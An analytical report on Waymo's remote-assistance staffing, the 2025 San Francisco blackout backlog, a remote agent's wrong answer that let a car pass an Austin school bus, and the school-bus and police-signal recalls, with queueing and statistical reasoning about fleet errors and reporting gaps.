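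### How many agents, and how fast?

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though some vehicles would have been parked or charging. About half the agents were in the Philippines. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies.

This appears to be the latest staffing figure, and the fleet has grown since. Waymo's cars were in 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Its November recall over closed lanes covered 4,488 vehicles, so if Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty, each would cover about 64.

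None of the other companies told Senator Edward J. Markey how many agents they have. The table combines their letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on his investigation. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the agent.

| Company | Where the agents work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
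| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |

These delays are a small part of the wait for remote assistance, although Markey's office treats them as a serious risk. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the time the agent needs to look and respond, is "a matter of seconds", so the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines hardly changes it. A worst-case figure for the whole wait would be more informative, but Waymo didn't give one, and the other companies gave no figure for it in their letters, not even an average.

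All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo considers its rate a trade secret and says only that requests per mile have fallen. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles have fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but these percentages don't show how the total number of interactions has changed.

The rate of requests can't be worked out from staffing either. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in February, or about 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. If an answer takes ten seconds, an agent could handle 360 requests an hour, so the staffing is consistent with any rate from almost zero to about one request per mile.

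### What passengers are told

Waymo's passengers get instructions from the app, a safety video, the screen in the car and a separate support team. If the car can't continue, Waymo tells them to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, but they may leave if they think that's best. When the software detects that a trip has been interrupted, the support team contacts the passengers. They can also call the team through the app or the screen.

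After the blackout, Waymo described these messages to the CPUC but didn't mention telling passengers that the car is waiting for an agent or how long the wait may be. Passengers would need that information to judge whether to get out at a dark junction. At Tesla, the staff who help the car can also talk to its passengers. Motional's agents can't see or hear inside the cabin.

### The San Francisco blackout

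On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected about 125,000 homes and businesses (Mission Local, 2025). Traffic signals across the city went dark, and officials asked people to stay at home.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars did this successfully at more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and a surge of these requests created a backlog.

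| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars begin to encounter dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance is dispatched, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
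| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters are called to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The times of the emergency calls come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the CPUC. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency thinks the true number was higher because its staff were too busy to record every incident.

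Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the total also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

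Suspending the service stopped new rides but didn't free the cars that were already stuck. At a city hearing in March, Sam Cooper of Waymo said the company had let trips in progress continue because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The company had also relied on the power utility's estimates of when the lights would return, which were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

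Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had some earlier warning of this weakness, because during an emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers called the line five times without getting an effective response, and the mayor eventually texted the company.

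Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops. At a CPUC conference on January 9, its representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company released the total three weeks later. It has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, which would show how much of the congestion its cars caused.

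### How a small queue becomes a large one

A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose 800 cars share 60 agents, each request takes an agent one minute, and a car stands still from when it asks until it has its answer. The agents can handle 60 requests a minute.

If each car requests help once per hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive each minute, so most of the agents are idle and no backlog forms. If each car requests help once every ten minutes of driving, 800 moving cars would send 80 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 60. The queue grows until 200 cars are stopped, with 60 being answered and 140 waiting. The 600 cars still driving then send only 60 requests a minute, so the queue stops growing.

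The average stop follows from the same reasoning. Each car alternates between driving for T minutes and standing for R minutes, so N cars send N / (T + R) requests a minute. When the agents are fully busy, this must equal their capacity C:

R = N / C − T = 800 / 60 − 10 ≈ 3.3 minutes

| Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars standing | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 787 | 13 | 1 minute |
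| 20 minutes | 762 | 38 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 200 | 3.3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 500 | 8.3 minutes |

If cars need help after every 10 minutes of driving instead of every 20, five times as many are stopped at once. When requests are that frequent, the backlog also depends heavily on how fast the agents work. If the scenes are more confusing than usual and each answer takes 90 seconds instead of 60, the agents can handle only 40 requests a minute. The average stop then rises to 10 minutes, and 400 cars are stopped at once.

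The real figures are unknown. Sixty is probably an overestimate of the agents available for the 800 cars, since Waymo's agents were also serving other cities that evening. The calculation also leaves out how stopped cars affect each other. A car stopped at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, which creates more unusual scenes and probably more requests for help.

### Why doubts that arise together are different

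On an ordinary day, if 800 cars each ask for help about once an hour, for unrelated reasons, the number of requests per minute averages 13, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. Thirty agents would be enough in almost every minute, so a manager who studied months of such data might reasonably conclude that the 60 agents in this example provided a large reserve.

That conclusion depends on the requests being independent. When one car meets a badly parked lorry and another meets a broken signal, their requests average out across a large fleet. A blackout gives every car in the area the same problem at once. In the example, it raises all 800 request rates sixfold, and a larger fleet no longer evens out the demand. A backup fails for a similar reason if it has the same blind spot as the main software.

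Asking for help also causes more delay when the queue is long. Waymo told Markey that a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, as an extra check. That check takes a few seconds when an agent is free, but during a backlog it could hold the car at a junction for several minutes and delay every car behind it in the queue, including some that really need help. A better rule would raise the threshold for asking as the expected wait grows, provided that the car is confident enough to proceed alone. Waymo adopted its confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, when the fleet was much smaller, and acknowledged after the blackout that it had to adapt them to its current scale.

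The agents were also answering nearly the same question repeatedly. Once a person has confirmed that a district has no power, further requests to check whether a signal there is dark add little information. A car may still need help with the traffic at its junction.

### What Waymo changed, and what its critics want

Waymo's main change is that it can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars send fewer repeated requests about dark signals. In the example, if this doubled the driving time between requests from 10 minutes to 20, the number of standing cars would fall from 200 to 38 without adding agents. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests, so that it can respond sooner. At the March hearing, it described a system for prioritizing operational problems and more training for the people who answer the emergency line.

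These changes are sensible, but the regional marking covers only power cuts. An earthquake would lead cars across the whole fleet to send other kinds of requests, which someone would have to recognise quickly. It could also cut the cars' connection to the agents. The December outage affected mobile networks too, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews in a natural disaster.

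In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith objects that remote assistance may treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. He noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are standing in a line, as Mission Local reported at some corners, answering the fourth car's request doesn't help until the first three have moved. A system that handles requests in order of arrival could use much of its capacity on cars that are still blocked, while one that took the cars' positions into account would start with the car at the front. Smith wrote that the companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than a shortage of agents would. He presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not published how it orders its queue.

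He also questions whether such a car is fully Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane while it waits, as a human driver would not, he argues that Level 3 might be more appropriate. A Level 4 car should reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and a stop in the middle of a junction is a poor example of one.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that what happened during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The slow suspension of service and the unanswered calls fit that view. But the cars were designed to wait at dark signals, so management and software were probably both at fault. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

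San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, to make companies test them with local agencies, and to give cities data on where and how long cars stop. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 50 minutes on hold with the 30 seconds that he said the law requires. He wanted Waymo to hire more staff and to be able to call in many more during an emergency. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of agents to cars or say when it would increase its capacity.

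### When the helper is wrong

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a road in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

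The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo car moved and one after it. Nobody was hit.

The car had behaved correctly until it got the answer from remote staff. That answer led it to break the law, even though the check was meant to make it safer. Without remote assistance, the car might have stayed where it was or might have gone.

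All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would not follow unsafe advice. His office argues that the Austin event casts doubt on this. The assurance is more plausible when an agent suggests a path, because the car can detect a cyclist on it and refuse, than when the car asks what a scene means. In that case the car's own software is unsure, so it has much less to check the answer against.

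It does have some evidence, though, and it can combine that with the answer using Bayes' rule. Suppose that the car thought there was a 90% chance that the bus's signals were active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. A "No" then changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of active signals to

9 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.09

which is a probability of about 8%. If agents are wrong 10% of the time in scenes as confusing as this one, the odds become 1 to 1 and the probability is 50%. Even 8% is far too high for driving past a bus that may have children crossing in front of it, when the alternative is to wait a little longer. A car that treated the answer as evidence would have stayed put or asked a second agent. The NTSB has not reported how sure the car was, so this can't show that its software ignored strong evidence of its own.

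The NTSB also has not explained why the agent said "No". Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at out-of-date images. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. Network delay probably wasn't the cause either, because the stop arms were still out when the car passed. The video may have been unclear, or the agent may have answered too quickly. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, but there is no evidence that it did here.

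Waymo says it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That may prevent the same person from repeating the error, but people who answer many short questions will sometimes be wrong. If 800 cars each sent one request an hour for ten hours a day, and agents were wrong once in 1,000 answers, the fleet would receive eight wrong answers a day. Most would probably be harmless. Regulators would need the request rate, which all seven companies withheld, and the error rate for each kind of question to estimate how many were harmful.

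International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the Austin event was one of many in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, and that in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the company's earlier recall had worked.

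## Once an error is found, does the correction hold?

Waymo can send a software correction to all its robotaxis within days, but any new error in an update spreads just as quickly. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began passing school buses that had stopped to load or unload children. Waymo installed a correction that November, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the correction.

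### From one bad event to a new release

Suppose a car stops for a school bus and then moves off while children are still boarding. Correcting that error across a fleet takes roughly seven steps:

1. The car saves the event. It keeps a short rolling recording from its sensors and preserves it when something triggers a save, such as hard braking or a request to remote staff.
2. Engineers search the fleet's stored drives for similar events, including encounters with stopped buses that went well.
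3. People label the recordings, marking where the bus was, whether its stop arm was out and what the car should have done. Software can do some of this with hindsight, because a later frame often makes an earlier one clear.
4. Engineers retrain a network, change a rule or narrow the operational design domain.
5. They run the new software on the recorded events, on altered copies of them (a lorry now hides the stop arm, say) and on a large set of unrelated old scenarios.
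6. They install it in a few cars first, then in the rest.
7. They count how often the error recurs, relative to how often the cars meet the situation.

A recording stays the same whatever the new software does. If the new version waits where the old one drove on, a simulator has to generate what happens next, including what impatient drivers behind the car would do.

The last step needs a lot of data. If a car fails at a share p of stopped buses, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is

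P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If software fails in a fraction p of encounters, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. If the old software failed at 1 bus in 500, engineers would need about 1,500 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the new rate is lower. To show with the same confidence that it is at least ten times lower, they would need about 15,000. A month without failures after an update may therefore be very weak evidence that the correction worked.

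### Choosing which recordings to label

A fleet's cameras produce far more images than people can label. Active learning uses the model's uncertainty to choose which ones people label first.

The most useful images to label are those with high epistemic uncertainty, such as ones on which several versions of a network disagree. Labelling a distant, blurred shape would teach the network little. Engineers also choose images from different scenes, since they might otherwise pay to label fifty nearly identical frames of one unusual lorry.

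In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. It needed 835 labelled images to reach a 5% error rate when the images were chosen at random, but only 335 when they were chosen because repeated dropout passes disagreed on them. In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues at Nvidia (2020) tried to improve the detection of pedestrians and bicycles at night for self-driving cars. They compared images selected by their system with images picked by experts. At a similar labelling cost, the system's images improved average precision about three times as much for pedestrians and 4.4 times as much for bicycles, although ratios like these can describe small gains.

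### Confident errors escape the filter

When the network is confidently wrong about an image, the image gets a low uncertainty score, so active learning leaves it unlabelled. Suppose a million recorded frames contain 2,000 errors, 1,200 with high uncertainty and 800 with low. Engineers label the 10,000 most uncertain frames, which include 1,100 of the errors, and retraining corrects those 1,100 but no others.

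| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with high uncertainty | 1,200 | 100 |
| Errors with low uncertainty | 800 | 800 |
| Share of errors that are confident | 40% | 89% |

The car now makes fewer than half as many errors, but nearly all the remaining ones come without warning. In practice, retraining would also correct some of the confident errors by chance, but the car's uncertainty would still predict its mistakes less well than before. An engineer who looked only at the total number of errors would miss this decline.

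Finding confident errors takes evidence from outside the model. Lidar data may conflict with the camera data, a later frame may show that the "open road" was a trailer, or other people may complain. Random sampling also helps a little, since a sample of 10,000 frames from the million would contain about eight of the 800 confident errors, enough to show that they exist.

A filter based on the detector's uncertainty would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus error. The cars had already stopped or slowed for the bus, so they seem to have detected it. The mistake came when the software then decided to go.

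### Why the cars moved off too soon

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This feature began causing a new error after the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because the car's software classified it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle.

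This is how a change to one behaviour can harm another. Waymo has not said whether the new predictions were better overall, but even a real improvement can break things that used to work. Suppose the old software fails 500 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new software fails 400. The new version may have corrected 250 failures and introduced 150. If a few of those 150 involve children at a bus stop, the release could be more dangerous despite failing fewer scenarios. Engineers therefore have to give more weight to failures that could hurt somebody and compare the two versions scenario by scenario, which they can do only for situations in their test set.

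Waymo's cars had put keeping out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus, and the correction reversed that priority. The later freeway recall involved a similar conflict, since Waymo said its cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August software reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds, the first known event |
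| October | Waymo notices that its cars are passing more buses, and engineers find the cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs it in all 3,067 affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |
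| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

NHTSA opened its 2025 evaluation after an incident in Atlanta. A self-driving car stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus, near the students getting off, and along the bus's other side past the stop arm.

Waymo's early response was fairly quick. It noticed the first event through its own monitoring, without a police citation, and all the cars had the correction eight weeks later. Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations and no collisions. The last citation was on November 14, three days before the rollout ended, so the car involved may still have had the old software.

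When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). The Austin school district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it considered the correction sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). It later acted differently over floods and closed freeways, restricting where the cars could go while engineers worked on a remedy. A restriction during school hours would have kept Waymo's cars off the road during some busy periods, but it would have protected children even if the correction failed.

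### Did the correction work?

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin after the recall, a school district spokesperson told Education Week (2026). Cameras on the buses recorded the violations. The district had counted 20 in the school year by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and Education Week reported 23 later that month. Press reports from November 2026 still give 19 for Austin, plus six in Atlanta, so the figure of 19 is probably an old count.

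On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed, but will assess whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

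Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the reply and notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents. The cars ran the faulty software for about nine school weeks, and roughly 35 more passed between the correction and the query. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 80% of them would have come after the correction. If only 51% did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters. Both cases fit NHTSA's statement, and in both the cars still passed buses after the correction.

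Judging by Waymo's reply, its cars had probably improved, unless police or school districts had changed how they issued citations. There were about 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November. If an average of one Waymo car a week had still been passing a bus illegally, and 40% of these incidents had led to a citation, eight citations would be expected, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000. However, Waymo's reply covered only citations, so its cars may still have passed some buses illegally without being cited.

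Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mostly between November and March. In that case, the first correction was incomplete and a later change was more effective. This explanation fits the limited public information, but NHTSA has the incident dates and could confirm or reject it.

The later incidents may also have had a different cause. On January 12, the car moved because a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. The November update addressed cases where the software classified the car as being in the way, so it could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented that error. An illegal pass endangers a child crossing the road whatever its cause. If engineers close a case after correcting one cause, the dangerous behaviour can continue, so the seventh step has to count every illegal pass.

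### An officer who disappears from view

A second recall also involved cars that stopped correctly and then moved too soon. On November 19, 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they might not stay stopped after a police officer signalled them to. The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

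Waymo had already completed the update on November 6. The Chinese news outlet 界面 reports in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) that the recall covers software older than the September 17 version. If that version contained the correction, the rollout took about seven weeks, compared with 12 days for the school-bus update.

Waymo has not published a detailed cause, but the description suggests a problem of memory. There are two simple rules for when a stopped car may go:

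- Go when the car no longer detects a reason to wait.
- Go when the car detects that the reason to wait has ended.

Under the first rule, the car can go as soon as a passing lorry hides the officer. Under the second, it waits until the officer waves it on or it can see that the officer has left. The second rule is safer when an officer is controlling the junction, but it creates a new error, because the officer may leave while the lorry blocks the view and the car may then wait for a signal that never comes. During the San Francisco blackout, cars waiting for permission blocked ambulances and fire engines.

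A good correction therefore needs a third part, such as a time limit after which the car asks remote staff. Each of these parts has its own failures, so engineers have to test them together. *Waymo has not said which approach it chose.*

### What operators have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had one day to file a first report on a serious crash. A 2025 amendment extended that deadline to five days. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened, January 23, 2026, and filed the required report on January 28.

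California's Department of Motor Vehicles separately requires a report within 10 days of any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. Since July 2026, state law has let police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice to the department. The state's utilities regulator collects data on cars that stop and can't continue.

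The police notices are important because they can record violations that don't involve a crash. But an officer has to see the violation, and many dangerous events have no witness outside the company.

| Event | Does the federal crash order cover it? | How else the public might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | Yes | California collision report |
| The car passes a loading school bus without hitting anyone | No | Bus camera, police notice or recall |
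| The car enters a closed lane without hitting anything | No | Highway patrol or recall |
| The car brakes just in time for a child | No | A passenger's or bystander's video |
| A monitor raises an alarm and the car slows down | No | Usually nothing |

None of the school-bus violations caused a collision, so they would not have appeared in crash reports. They were recorded because Austin's buses happened to carry cameras. A similar weakness at, say, unmarked playground exits would have no such record. If one dangerous pass in 1,000 ends in a crash, a fleet will make on average 1,000 dangerous passes for each crash report.

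Companies must also tell NHTSA when they decide that a safety defect exists, which is why the mechanism behind the school-bus error is public. But that decision is the company's, and in this case the company made it 15 days after every car had the correction and six weeks after NHTSA started asking questions.

Publishing raw counts of internal alarms could make a more careful company look worse, because a sensitive monitor would produce more alarms than a poor one. A fairer measure would be the number of times a car broke a specific rule divided by the number of times it met the situation. Waymo has published neither number for school buses.

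### How a low crash rate fits with repeated errors

Rivers cites a September 2026 figure from Waymo, which says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. They compared the cars' crashes per mile with estimated human rates in the same cities.

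The company produces the comparison, which depends on choosing the right human benchmark. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. It doesn't conflict with the school-bus record, because an average over all miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation.

Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. If they drove 4 million miles a week, Waymo's pace in February 2026, they would have about 42 serious crashes a year. A fleet with a 95% lower rate would have about two. Suppose also that this fleet has a fault that makes it pass stopped school buses illegally, and that one in 1,000 of those passes leads to a serious crash.

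| Illegal passes a year | Extra serious crashes a year | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 94.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 92.6% |

A thousand illegal passes of school buses a year would be a scandal, but they would barely change the crash rate, which is therefore almost useless for judging whether the correction held. Likewise, the school-bus violations are poor evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

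The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the real figure could be lower. Waymo argues in its recall report that the cars were fully able to detect pedestrians and avoid collisions as they passed the buses. That ability helps when a child is in plain view, but a bus hides children who cross in front of it, and a car that detects a child only at the last moment may not have room to stop.

Human drivers also break this law. Five passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before it decided on the recall. If people pass stopped buses more often than Waymo's cars do, the cars could still be an improvement, but Waymo has not published that comparison.

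Repeated errors still matter because a fault in shared software, unlike one driver's carelessness, affects every car that meets the same situation, so the number of errors grows with the fleet. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, about five times its current fleet. If the error rate and the mileage per car stayed the same, 100 illegal passes a year would become about 500. New kinds of road could add errors that the existing crash rate doesn't reflect, because most of the miles used to calculate it came from places where the cars already drove well.
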